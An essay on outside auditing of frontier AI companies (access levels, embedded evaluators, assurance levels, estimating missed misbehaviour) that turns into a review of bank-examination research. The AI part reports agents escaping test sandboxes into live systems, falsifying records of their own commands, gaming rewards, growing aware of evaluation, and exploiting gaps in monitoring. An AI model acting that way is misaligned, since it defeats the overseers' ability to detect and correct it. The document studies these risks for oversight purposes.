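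The paper argues that companies can combine technical and legal protection. They can keep the weights behind an interface, make accounts expire automatically, log who opened which file, and give each evaluator only what the task requires. Nondisclosure agreements cover some of the remaining risk, and secure rooms and privacy technology might reduce it further. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise recommends that security concerns not delay safety-critical evaluations.

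These measures protect a company's files better than its design ideas. Bucknall and Trager asked interpretability researchers whether an interface could let them study a model's internals without revealing its exact parameters. One thought it might be possible to map the model's structure abstractly. Another thought any such interface would reveal a lot about the architecture, including the number and sizes of its components. A company that provides activations should therefore expect to reveal some of the model's design and to rely on contracts to stop the auditor from passing it on.

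Charnock and colleagues admit that the people who know how to build these protections may be busy. They suggest common standards to reduce the time companies and auditors spend negotiating, and one staff member to coordinate each evaluation. A company that can't spare people for a long test could offer log-probabilities or more background information to make a short one more productive.

This reply is weaker than the one about secrecy. OpenAI's work with AISI required custom engineering and frequent meetings for months, and a coordinator wouldn't have removed the need for either. The cost per test should fall as companies reuse the interfaces for later models, but each new safeguard may need new tools and explanations. Common standards were also missing when RUSI brought together about 40 experts to discuss them. Its *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that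 there was no shared operational definition of access, risk or appropriate safeguards.

Even a well-built interface to a model doesn't let an auditor check what the company says about itself. At AL1, the company can simply assert what its internal tests found. OpenAI, for example, once told METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's own results. AL3 would replace such assertions with full reports and transcripts, but an outside auditor would still depend on the company to find them all and hand them over.

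## The case for working inside the company

An auditor who can run any computation on a model still can't tell from the model whether anyone at the company is monitoring what it does. Supporters of embedded evaluation think this gap is growing as companies use their models more internally, where problems can occur before there is a release candidate to test.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), from the nonprofit GovAI, collects the recent cases. Jacob Charnock also led the January paper on access levels, but this one is more about the company than the model. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's internal testing. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into the live systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests that had internet access by mistake. One of Meta's models compromised another company's systems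 in much the same way.

The company's own set-up was part of the cause each time. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1 percent of traffic, but its chain-of-thought monitors didn't run on the cybersecurity tests in which the agents escaped. A company can monitor almost all of one kind of activity and none of another, and nobody could discover that gap by questioning the model.

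Training errors can also go unnoticed. At Anthropic, a technical error made rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning in 8 percent of training episodes. This could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Anthropic found and published the error itself, so the example shows that such faults exist but is weaker evidence that finding them takes an outsider.

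### The pledges of autumn 2026

Amodei made embedded evaluators the first step of his September plan for slowing AI development. He promised a team such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how Anthropic trains its models and how the finished models behave. According to Charnock and colleagues, the offer includes desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's internal risk-assessment staff.

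His main reason is verification. If a company promised to develop AI more slowly, people who only test its products would struggle to tell whether it had kept its word. Published reports don't solve this. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's concession that, although Anthropic's safety documents run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

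Amodei points to bank supervisors as a model. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps staff permanently on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant. Amodei also called on governments to require the same access at other frontier companies. METR now works by invitation, so a requirement would make the comparison closer.

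OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon also pledged employee-like access, but OpenAI's first arrangements give outsiders less than that. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

On 29 September the White House published an Accord on Super Intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that it commits them to four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by their boards. The commitments are voluntary, but the White House was considering whether to make them binding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says the Accord advocated steps similar to his own. But a company could commission an external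 audit without letting the auditors work inside the company. Amodei's outline for legislation lists "testing and auditing" and "embedded evaluators" as separate requirements.

Some commentators were skeptical. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the White House's terms as "police yourselves". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Embedded evaluators address this criticism because outsiders would do the checking, but only partly as long as the companies choose those outsiders and can end the arrangement.

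### What a test of the finished model misses

Apollo Research lists three limits of testing the final checkpoint, all of which other people had raised before.

Some of the most severe loss-of-control risks may arise during internal deployment. A misaligned model might run itself somewhere in the company without permission, or try to poison its successor. Many risks also depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use and how staff respond to an alarm. A third reason for working inside the company is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Apollo also bases its case for white-box access on this problem.

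Working inside the company helps most directly with examining procedures, which outsiders can hardly do any other way. It doesn't stop a model from recognising a test, but it may let an evaluator read what the model did during ordinary work, when it had less reason to think anyone was testing it.

Auditors also have reason to examine how a model changed during training. Scheming can increase and then disappear from view if the model stops spelling out its reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the model's stated awareness of being evaluated rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent during one stage of training. A tester who has only the last checkpoint can see only where such a trend ended. This is mostly a reason to give testers earlier checkpoints, which a company can do through an API. Testers need to work inside the company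 to find out what in the training data or the reward caused the change.

Apollo Research's team at OpenAI has four questions to answer about whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Apollo thinks developers can safely continue only if they can confidently claim a clean answer to each. These claims depend on one another. The claim that no model attempted subversion during internal deployment rests on nobody having seen an attempt, which is weak evidence unless the company would have detected one. So finding that models have stopped writing legible reasoning also weakens the claim about internal deployment, even if the logs show no attempts.

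Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) bases the whole assessment on the developer's stated safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or falsify before reporting publicly. This improves on general assurances because the developer has to commit to something that can turn out false. The weakness is that nobody checks a claim the company never makes. Apollo presents the principles as a minimum and warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

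Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their training runs than any third party could learn. But it argues that spotting scheming takes different skills from building models, and that one team of outside specialists can apply those skills at several companies. The team can use what it learns at one company elsewhere only if such assessments become normal. Apollo adds that an outsider could review sensitive material and publish only its conclusion. This protects secrets well, but readers then have to trust Apollo instead of the company.

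### GovAI's plan for embedded assessments

Charnock and colleagues make the broadest argument for having auditors work inside the company. They say the main benefit is deeper access to sensitive information, and most of their other points follow from that.

An auditing team inside the company can test the live system, compare documented procedures with what staff do, and ask for more when an answer looks odd. It also already has contracts and passwords in place if an incident occurs. The company could instead build a copy of its internal environment for a remote auditor to test, with the same monitors, tools and permissions, but the auditor would have trouble checking that the copy matched the original. The copy would also soon be out of date, because the company constantly adds models and tools, and maintaining it might be more trouble than letting the auditor in.

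The authors also think embedding auditors can be safer for the company. Remote access to a model's internals means sending credentials over the internet, whereas on site the company can require auditors to use its laptops, work in locked rooms and be escorted.

One of the three objections they discuss is that evaluators will pick up trade secrets, sometimes just by overhearing a conversation. They propose the usual limits on access, plus a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. If that period is strict enough, an evaluator might even be less of a risk than an employee who can leave for a rival directly.

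Another concern is that evaluators will find something embarrassing or unlawful. The paper's answer is that companies will largely have to accept this, because finding such things is the purpose of the assessment. But the legal risk is real. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court made the bank hand over its security consultant's report. While embedded assessments are voluntary, only companies that agree to them take on this kind of risk, which could discourage the companies that are willing to be open.

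Cost is the remaining objection, and it is probably a bigger problem for the evaluators than for the companies, because so few organisations can do this work. The authors expect demand to bring in more evaluators but don't say how long that would take.

Much depends on the details, which they organise as seven questions:

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
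| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access of employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until they finish, continuously | Continuously |
| When does an assessment happen? | When the company likes, on a schedule, after certain events, unannounced | Continuously, with a targeted investigation after serious incidents or major changes |
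| What terms apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agree all four in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, the fact of the review, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body, a government body | The senior employee responsible for safety, then the board or a similar body |

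The paper describes how evaluators would check monitoring coverage. Companies often run cheap monitors on most agent activity and save the strong ones for the risky part, so evaluators would check whether the sorting rule ever sends risky activity to a weak monitor, and whether an agent can make its own activity bypass monitoring. They would also try to fool the monitors and follow flags until they are resolved, since a later filter may discard a flag before any person sees it, or a reviewer may get to it after the damage.

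To test security controls, evaluators would tell a capable model to try to escape from a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) that the company uses, and see whether anyone notices. They would also check whether agents can obtain passwords or computing power beyond what their tasks need. Nobody appears to have tried an embedded assessment of this kind yet, and companies may be reluctant to show outsiders the controls that an attacker would most like to see.

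For alignment, evaluators would check a random sample of training environments to see whether a model could earn reward by cheating. They would also ask the company's researchers whether current methods will still work in three, six and twelve months. The answers would only be opinions, but the researchers may know about undocumented problems.

Evaluators are advised to stay continuously because the company's systems change quickly. An assessment of the monitors in March may be a poor guide to the monitors in June. A company that decides when to invite evaluators may also do so mainly when it expects good results. However, evaluators who share an office with company staff for a year may start to see things the company's way. One suggested safeguard is for colleagues who don't work at the company to review the findings from time to time. Repeated visits of flexible length are accepted as a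 stopgap, but not as an equal alternative.

The evaluators would keep editorial control of their reports. The company could remove sensitive details but not findings it dislikes, and the evaluators would say whether the removals matter to their conclusions. The company would then publish its own response, with a timetable and reasons for anything it declines to do. The quarterly schedule matches California's default for the summaries developers must send the state on catastrophic risk from internal use.

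The paper also mentions an exit clause, which would let a company withhold the findings and disclose only the purpose and dates of the review. The paper suggests this might persuade more companies to take part. But it would also defeat most of the purpose of the paper's reporting recommendation, because a company would be most tempted to use the clause when the findings were bad.

### METR's check on the company's own record

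Under METR's method of October 2026, evaluators first survey the misbehaviour the company has already recorded, then test whether that record understates the risk. METR asks for transcripts, checkpoints and computing capacity to do this.

The second step matters because a company can only record what it notices. If monitors cover 90 percent of agent activity and catch 80 percent of the misbehaviour there, they will find 72 percent of the total (0.9 × 0.8), so 36 recorded cases would imply about 50 in total. The estimate depends on the catch rate. Charnock and colleagues cite METR research in which monitors caught 80 percent of bad behaviour on average when they could read the agent's reasoning, and 52 percent when they couldn't. At 52 percent, the same 36 cases would imply about 77.

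Even this correction assumes that agents misbehave as often when they are unmonitored as when they are monitored. If an agent seeks out gaps in the monitoring, the true figure could be much higher. This is a good reason to test the monitors and models directly as well as counting incidents.

Everything METR asks for has a fairly clear use here. Evaluators can search transcripts for cases the monitors missed and judge whether the recorded cases were worse than the company thought. They can use checkpoints to put a model back into a similar situation and see how often it misbehaves, or to find out whether an earlier version misbehaved more openly. Both take a lot of computing, partly because a small team can't read everything itself and has to use AI models as readers. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident spent roughly $400,000 on AI-assisted analysis alone.

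Transcripts can be wrong, as in that incident, where agents had learned to falsify the record of their own commands. An evaluator with only the transcripts has little chance of noticing this, but the chance improves if they can also see the systems that produced them. This seems to be one of the stronger reasons to give evaluators access to the company's infrastructure as well as its records.

### How much an audit can assure

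Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how far anyone can rely on an audit's conclusion, whereas the January paper's three access levels describe what an auditor receives. Somebody who relies on an audit needs to know how confident the auditor can be, and that depends on how much the auditor had to take on trust.

At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and the authors recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and it covers risks across the whole company. The authors want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 in the near term. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4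 is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

Higher levels require more access. Depending on the audit, this could include model internals, training processes, records of how the company divides its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues mainly want to prevent what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. An auditor might test one model thoroughly, find it well behaved, and call the company safe without learning that a different model runs unmonitored in its research department.

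None of this strictly requires a permanent team. One proposal is to show the most sensitive material to a few auditors on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement, and to use AI to summarise what the company can't share directly.

This proposal and the GovAI paper agree on a great deal, but they share four authors. The Brundage paper's longer author list also includes staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who would do much of the auditing. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from separate groups.

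Brundage and colleagues differ from GovAI on how to keep an audit current. They would combine periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, with reviews after major events and automated monitoring of things that change quickly. Auditors would state the assumptions behind every finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true. If a company replaced its monitoring system a week after the auditors approved it, the approval would no longer count.

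## What bank examiners learn that filings do not show

An audit finding can lapse when the company changes its systems. Nobody has measured how long findings about AI companies usually last, but researchers have measured this for banks, which examiners visit at uneven intervals.

### What the agencies learned in the 1980s

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency adopted computerised monitoring on the advice of the accounting firm Haskins & Sells, which also told it to review fewer of a bank's individual assets and ask banks for more reports. The agency lengthened the usual time between examinations from 12 months to 18. According to the FDIC history, the agency became so closely associated with off-site monitoring that the cake at its 120th-anniversary party in 1983 was shaped like a computer.

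Other agencies also examined banks less often in the early and middle 1980s. Hirtle and Lopez (1999) point out in *Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations* that the number of full examinations fell most at small banks and at banks that supervisors believed to be sound. By the late 1980s, more than 250 banks were failing a year.

FDIC researchers later compared the filings of banks that failed in 1986 or 1987 with those of banks that survived. In 1982 the two groups had similar levels of equity, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses. It averaged 8.29 percent of assets at the banks that would fail and 8.84 percent at the others. By 1985 the figures were 4.86 and 8.63 percent, so the filings showed the distress clearly, but rather late. They did contain some earlier signs of risk. In 1982 the future failures had lent out 59.8 percent of their assets, against 49.6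 percent at the survivors. But a supervisor could hardly have treated every heavy lender as a future failure, since only about 2 percent of banks failed even in 1988, the worst year.

In 1991 Congress required a full on-site examination of most banks every year, or every 18 months for small banks in good condition. Two years later the Federal Reserve introduced a better statistical system for monitoring banks between visits. The FDIC concluded that remote monitoring complements visits, but a supervisor can't tell from that conclusion how much a visit adds or when the next one is due.

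### How researchers test the value of a visit

The usual test is to add the examiners' rating to a forecast based on filings. If the rating contained no new information, the forecast would not improve.

A forecast of bank failure can miss a bank that fails or raise a false alarm about one that survives. A false alarm may lead to a wasted visit, while a missed failure can cost the deposit insurance fund a great deal of money.

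As an example with invented numbers, suppose a supervisor watches 1,000 banks, 20 of which will fail within two years, and has enough staff to follow up on the 100 that look worst.

| What the supervisor uses (invented numbers) | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings only, before a visit | 16 | 4 | 84 |
| Filings plus a new rating, just after a visit | 18 | 2 | 82 |
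| A year-old rating only | 14 | 6 | 86 |
| Filings plus the year-old rating | 17 | 3 | 83 |

The new rating helps because examiners found two banks that were reporting bad loans as sound. On the list, those banks replace two others whose ratios looked poor but whose loan files were fine.

In the last two rows, the year-old rating does worse than the filings when used alone, but adding it to the filings helps the supervisor catch one more failure. Researchers have done studies that compare the rating with the filings and studies that add it to them. The first kind could conclude that the visit is out of date, even though the second finds that the rating still helps.

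### How soon a rating falls behind the filings

The best-known comparison of examiners' ratings with bank filings is *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life* (1995), by the Federal Reserve economists Cole and Gunther. They built a forecast from seven figures in the Call Report, including equity, net income, overdue loans and large certificates of deposit, which depositors can withdraw quickly when they get nervous. They estimated how these figures at the end of 1985 related to failures over roughly the next two years. They then used the figures for the end of 1987 to rank banks by their chance of failing between April 1988 and March 1990.

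They also ranked the same banks by their latest rating. A rating has only five values, so they ordered the banks within each grade by their average component score. They admit this was somewhat ad hoc, but other weightings of the components gave similar results. Of the 9,880 banks in their sample, 244 failed.

The table shows the share of failures that were among the 10 percent of banks each method ranked worst. Choosing 10 percent of banks at random would have caught about 10 percent of the failures.

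| Banks included, by date of latest rating | Number of banks | Caught by ratings | Caught by filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 1987 | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Last two quarters of 1987 | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Last three quarters of 1987 | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| Any time in 1987 | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| All banks | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |
| 1986 or earlier only | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

Ratings identified failing banks roughly as well as the filings did for about two quarters, and then did worse. Across the whole sample, a supervisor using only the ratings would have caught 74 percent of the failed banks, while one using only the filings would have caught 88 percent, or about 34 more banks.

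The narrow result for new ratings is a bit surprising, because examiners had seen the filings and much else. Cole and Gunther explain it partly by noting that the visits also make the filings more accurate. So when a new rating performs only as well as the filings, the visit may still have taught the supervisors something.

The oldest ratings may also look less reliable than they should. If supervisors mostly put off examining banks they believed sound, the failures in that group would include many banks that were sound at the last visit and deteriorated afterward, which an old rating is bound to miss. The 59 percent figure shows what could happen under the 1980s examination schedule, but it probably overstates how fast a typical rating loses its value.

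The published article, *Predicting Bank Failures* (Cole and Gunther, 1998), reaches much the same conclusion. A forecast from public accounts predicts failure better than the full set of ratings available at a given time, because ratings become noticeably less informative from the second or third quarter after examiners assign them. Cole and Gunther had found similar results for other two-year periods between 1988 and 1992, but too few banks failed after that to repeat the test.

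An old rating may still be useful to a supervisor who already has the filings, though the evidence above doesn't test this. Hirtle and Lopez cite a 1993 paper by Barker and Holdsworth, which found that ratings helped predict bank failure even after accounting for a wide range of public information.

### How long a visit keeps adding something

Hirtle and Lopez ran the second kind of test, in which the old rating only has to add information that the filings lack. They tested how well a supervisor could predict the rating a bank would get at its next full examination, rather than whether the bank would fail. This measures how well the supervisor knows the bank's present condition.

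The study used 49,455 examinations from 1989 to 1995 to build two forecasts. The first used Call Report figures from the quarter before the new examination, and details such as the bank's region and examining agency. The second added the bank's previous rating. Since both forecasts used up-to-date filings, any advantage of the second had to come from what examiners had learned last time that the filings still didn't show. The second forecast could weight the previous rating differently depending on its age, from one quarter to 17 or more.

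They then tested the forecasts on the following year's examinations, which is roughly the position a supervisor is in. Each forecast gave a probability for every rating from 1 to 5, and they scored it by the probability it had given to the rating the bank actually received:

score = −(1/N) × the sum, over N banks, of log(probability given to the actual rating)

A lower score is better. Suppose a forecast gives a bank a 30 percent chance of a 2, a 50 percent chance of a 3 and a 20 percent chance of a 4. With natural logarithms, the forecast scores 0.69 if the bank gets a 3 and 1.61 if it gets a 4. The score for a 4 is worse because the forecast gave it a lower probability.

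For examinations in 1990, adding a four-quarter-old rating improved the score by 0.160, which means the forecast gave the correct rating about 17 percent more probability on geometric average. A seven-quarter-old rating improved the score by only 0.029, and an eight-quarter-old one made it slightly worse.

In the same year, for banks whose last rating was up to six quarters old, forecasts based on filings alone were right for about 67 percent of new ratings. Adding the rating from the earlier visit raised this to about 75 percent, removing roughly a quarter of the errors. For banks with older ratings, both forecasts were right only about 40 percent of the time.

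Over the whole period, the information from a visit remained useful for between six and twelve quarters. After that, the old rating didn't help at all, so Hirtle and Lopez treat this range as an upper limit on the gap between visits and conclude that the annual examinations required by the 1991 law were reasonable. Ratings more than three years old usually made the forecast worse, because the weight that suited old ratings in one year didn't suit them in the next.

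The limit was six or seven quarters in the early years and ten to twelve after 1991. Hirtle and Lopez think information went out of date faster when the industry was in trouble, which makes sense because banks' condition changes faster then. But there is less evidence for this than for the general decay. Their 1989 data include only 51 examinations that followed a gap of more than three years, so the weights on very old ratings in the early forecasts were based on little data. The difference between bad and good years was also less clear when they tested the forecasts on a random 25% of each year's examinations that they had set aside.

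Supervisors don't choose examination dates at random, which could have distorted the result. If they visit sooner when they suspect something has changed, the banks they leave alone will be the stable ones, and old ratings will seem to last longer than they would at other banks. In this sample, 58 percent of banks rated 3 to 5 had been examined within the previous four quarters, against about 45 percent of those rated 1 or 2. Hirtle and Lopez replaced the actual gaps between visits with gaps predicted from changes in the banks' accounts, and the results barely changed.

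### Why one answer is six months and the other is up to three years

The two estimates differ mostly because each pair of researchers asked a different question. Cole and Gunther estimate that a rating becomes a worse guide than new filings after six months, while Hirtle and Lopez estimate that it keeps adding information to those filings for 18 months to three years. As in the invented example, a rating can become the worse guide long before it stops adding anything.

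They also predicted different outcomes. Failures are rare and mostly happen at banks whose condition is changing quickly, whereas most of Hirtle and Lopez's banks stayed healthy. A two-year-old rating of 2 is often still right because little has changed at the bank.

A bank's next rating is an imperfect measure of how long examiners' information stays useful, because it is another examiner's opinion, and that examiner has probably read the last report. If examiners hesitate to depart from the previous grade, an old rating will predict the new one even when it contains little information about the bank. The information would then seem to last longer than it does.

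Supervisors usually decide when to close a bank, so failure is a less objective measure than it seems. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, October 2025) reported that supervisors anticipate most failures with a high degree of accuracy. A revised version emphasizes instead that failures typically result from supervisors' decisions to close banks, which they base on hard information about book equity. Banks report book equity in the Call Report, so a forecast from filings has a built-in advantage at predicting failure because it uses the same figure that leads supervisors to act.

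Hirtle and Lopez's test is closer to the real decision in planning visits, since supervisors can use both the rating and the filings. Cole and Gunther's result is a useful warning against relying on the last visit alone.

### What investors had not yet noticed

Another way to avoid these problems is to compare examiners with investors. The price of a bank's shares or debt reflects its filings, along with news, analysts' research and rumour, so it is a harder benchmark to beat than a forecast from seven accounting figures. Examiners also don't set the price. If the price moves in the direction their confidential rating implied some time after the visit, they probably knew something investors didn't.

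Berger and Davies (1994), in *The Information Content of Bank Examinations*, applied this idea to banking companies whose shares traded actively between 1985 and 1989. They measured abnormal returns before and after each examination. An abnormal return is the difference between a share's actual return and the return the wider market would predict. They then compared examinations that raised, lowered or kept the bank's rating.

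The comparison was meant to separate three things investors might react to. An examination might reassure them that the books are honest, change what they expect regulators to do to the bank, or reveal news about its condition. Reassurance had almost no effect, expected discipline had a fairly small one, and bad news revealed by downgrades had a substantial one. The 1998 journal version, also titled *The information content of bank examinations*, described only the effect of bad news as consistently strong. Upgrades did not move share prices.

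Ratings are secret, so it isn't obvious how the news reached investors. Insiders could have traded on it illegally, but Berger and Davies also found signs that some of it came out through the banks' later financial statements.

Debt prices are arguably a better test than share prices, because lenders and examiners both care mostly about whether the bank will fail, while shareholders also care about how well it might do. *The Informational Advantage of Specialized Monitors* (DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues, 1998) therefore measured the risk premium on subordinated debt, which a failed company repays only after most of its other debts. The risk premium is the extra interest investors demand compared with US government debt.

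They first had to separate what examiners knew privately from what anyone could see in the accounts. They used 3,992 ratings of 1,079 national banks from 1986 to 1995 and predicted each rating from the bank's public figures. The prediction matched the actual rating 79 percent of the time. They treated the rest as private information:

private information = actual rating − rating expected from public figures

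Suppose a bank's public figures imply a 70 percent chance of a 2 rating and a 30 percent chance of a 3, where higher ratings are worse. The expected rating is 2.3. If the examiner gives the bank a 3, the difference is +0.7, which counts as bad news. If the examiner gives it a 2, the difference is −0.3, which counts as mildly good news.

They combined these differences for the banks owned by each of 61 large holding companies and compared the results with the companies' risk premiums from 1989 to 1995. Bad news up to four months old predicted changes in the premium as much as nine months ahead, but good news never predicted any. A one-standard-deviation increase in bad news was associated with a premium 0.28 percentage points higher in the same quarter, about 13 percent of the average premium.

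DeYoung and colleagues suggest that managers announce good news promptly and try to delay bad news, so examiners mostly discover bad news. This fits Berger and Davies's result on downgrades. These banks were among the most closely watched in the country, yet investors still took months to catch up with the examiners, which is a good reason to think a visit does more than collect paperwork faster.

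But examiners don't generally know more than the market. In *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance*, Berger, Davies and Flannery (2000) found that supervisors were generally less accurate than either the stock market or the bond market at predicting changes in the condition of large bank holding companies, except when the supervisors' assessment came from a recent on-site inspection. In a 1998 draft, Berger and colleagues had said only that supervisors may be more accurate when inspections are recent.

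Supervisors and bond rating agencies each had a modest amount of information that would have helped the other. DeYoung and colleagues report that in the 1998 draft, which covered 184 companies between 1989 and 1992, past supervisory ratings explained 4.1 percent of the variation in bond ratings that past bond ratings did not explain. The figure for measures of shareholder behavior was 1.6 percent.

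Curry, Elmer and Fissel found a "remarkable tendency" for share returns and other market measures to worsen long before supervisors formally lowered a bank's rating. This is compatible with the other studies, because investors may notice that a bank is in trouble and still not know how bad its loans are until examiners have read the files. Supervisors should therefore watch the share price between visits, if the bank has one. Most small banks don't, and DeYoung and colleagues expect examiners to discover more at such banks, although their study didn't include any.

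### How much is information and how much is judgement

The difference between a bank's actual rating and its predicted one includes everything the prediction couldn't explain. Some of that is private information, some is the examiner's judgement about what the information means, and some may just be differences in how strict examiners are.

*Bank Examiners' Information and Expertise and Their Role in Monitoring and Disciplining* (Calomiris and Carlson, 2018) uses National Archives records of the reports that examiners wrote on 205 national banks before the Panic of 1893. At the time, 41 examiners covered nearly 3,800 banks and typically spent two days on each. They visited each bank about once a year regardless of its condition, so the evidence is less distorted by supervisors choosing to visit troubled banks sooner.

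Each report ended with an estimate of the bank's likely losses. Calomiris and Carlson split the estimate into three parts: what public balance sheets could explain, what other figures in the report could explain, and a remainder that they attribute to the examiner's judgement. The remainder matched the written comments fairly well, for example on whether the managers were "capable and prudent". All three parts helped predict whether a bank survived the panic, how its profits developed and how much property it had to take over from borrowers who didn't pay.

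So even a quick visit produced two useful things beyond the public accounts. The first was figures such as the value of overdue loans, which someone without much training could have collected and a bank could in principle have mailed. The second was the examiner's opinion, which took skill to form. But these banks were in larger southern and western cities just before a severe panic, when a good examiner had a lot to find.

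*Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct modern attempt to measure what examiners learn that filings do not show. It covers 25,245 Federal Reserve examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies from 2005 to 2023. The paper predicts each new rating from the previous one and the company's accounts, plus stock market data where available. These predictions explained 70 to 80 percent of the variation in ratings, and much of that came from simple information. For publicly traded companies, going from 6 variables to 34 raised the share explained only from 68 to 71 percent.

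The prediction includes the previous rating, so what remains is only what the new examination changed, which is less than everything examiners know about a company.

On average, the actual rating was 0.219 grades from the predicted one. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that these departures were larger when examiners had more of an advantage over the public, as would be expected if private information causes them. Departures were 0.042 grades smaller, or about a fifth of the average, for publicly traded companies, which outsiders can study more easily. Departures were also slightly larger after on-site examinations than after remote ones, though this result weakened in comparisons of the same company under different examiners.

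A company's rating clearly depends on who examines it, and probably on when. An examiner who had rated other companies one grade more harshly than predicted would rate the next company about a quarter of a grade more harshly. Average ratings also shifted over time, from 0.28 grades more lenient than predicted at one point in the 2007–2009 financial crisis to 0.08 grades harsher in 2014. Some of that shift may not reflect a change in the examiners, because a prediction fitted to the whole period may work less well in a crisis.

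Beyhaghi and colleagues argue that information matters as well, because departures from the prediction are still correlated with what companies do later, even after controlling for each examiner's usual toughness. This rules out the simplest alternative, that some examiners are just harsh, but not the possibility that a normally balanced examiner misjudged one company. More contact with a company could also make the departures larger without making them more accurate, since an examiner can get a wrong impression from a meeting.

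Their result for lenient ratings supports this worry. A rating one grade more lenient than predicted was associated with more bad loans the following year, by 0.1 percentage points of assets against an average of 1.3. If examiners had been lenient because they had learned something good about a company, its loans should have done well. Perhaps leniency let the company take more risk, or perhaps the examiner was wrong, but neither explanation would amount to good private news. DeYoung and colleagues also found no value in examiners' good news, so a supervisor should probably give more weight to an examiner who is unexpectedly worried than to one who is unexpectedly reassured.

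### Which banks need the next visit

Visits seem to matter most at troubled banks, where what examiners learn also goes out of date soonest. Hirtle and Lopez repeated their test separately for banks rated 3, 4 or 5 at the previous visit. The old rating stopped helping after three to six quarters, compared with six to twelve for banks rated 1 or 2. But in five of the six years they forecast, a three-quarter-old rating improved the score more for the troubled banks than for the sound ones. In 1990, the improvement was 0.365 for troubled banks and 0.145 for sound ones.

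The shorter life in the troubled group may be partly a statistical effect. Hirtle and Lopez say that information has run out when they can no longer distinguish its benefit from chance. That happens sooner in a small group, and only 10 to 30 percent of their observations were in the troubled group. But other research suggests that the difference is at least partly real. DeYoung and colleagues cite a 1996 paper by O'Keefe and Dahl, who found that ratings became less reliable with age at banks whose finances were worsening but not at banks whose finances were improving. The journal version of *The information content of bank examinations* also reports that share prices reacted more to examinations of banks that already had unsatisfactory ratings.

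US supervisors already visit their worst banks more often. When Cole and Gunther wrote, banks rated 4 or 5 generally had two examinations a year. A sound, stable bank can go longer between examinations, because last year's rating is likely still right and its filings will probably show any change.

Problems are difficult to catch at a bank that got a good rating at its last examination, has deteriorated since, and still files healthy figures. A supervisor who decides where to go next using the old rating and the forecast from filings will leave that bank until last. FDIC staff note that forecasts from filings lose accuracy as the time between examinations grows, so waiting also makes the bank harder to find. This is a good argument for visiting every bank at some minimum interval, including those nobody has reason to suspect.

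## Whether inspections change what banks report and do

A bank's filings may already include losses that examiners made it report, so comparing ratings with filings may understate the effect of inspections. Other studies look directly at how inspections change what banks report and how they lend.

### Corrections that follow a visit

When a bank expects some borrowers not to repay, it records a cost called a provision, which lowers its profit and builds a reserve against the losses. Nobody knows the right amount in advance. A bank that sets aside too little overstates its profit and capital, and may escape the restrictions supervisors put on weak banks.

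Banks sometimes correct a Call Report months after filing it. Gunther and Moore (2002), in *Loss Underreporting and the Auditing Role of Bank Exams*, used these corrections to see what examinations change. They compared two versions of 25,514 year-end reports for 1996 to 1998, the one the Federal Reserve sent out 70 to 80 days after the year ended and the one on file in May 2000. Any difference was a later correction. They sorted the reports by when examiners next visited the bank.

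| First examination in the following year | Reports | Bank later lowered its capital figure | Bank later raised its provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 5,426 | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| April to June | 4,780 | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| July to September | 4,542 | 3.7% | 1.1% |
| October to December | 3,514 | 3.2% | 0.7% |
| None that year | 7,252 | 2.8% | 0.7% |

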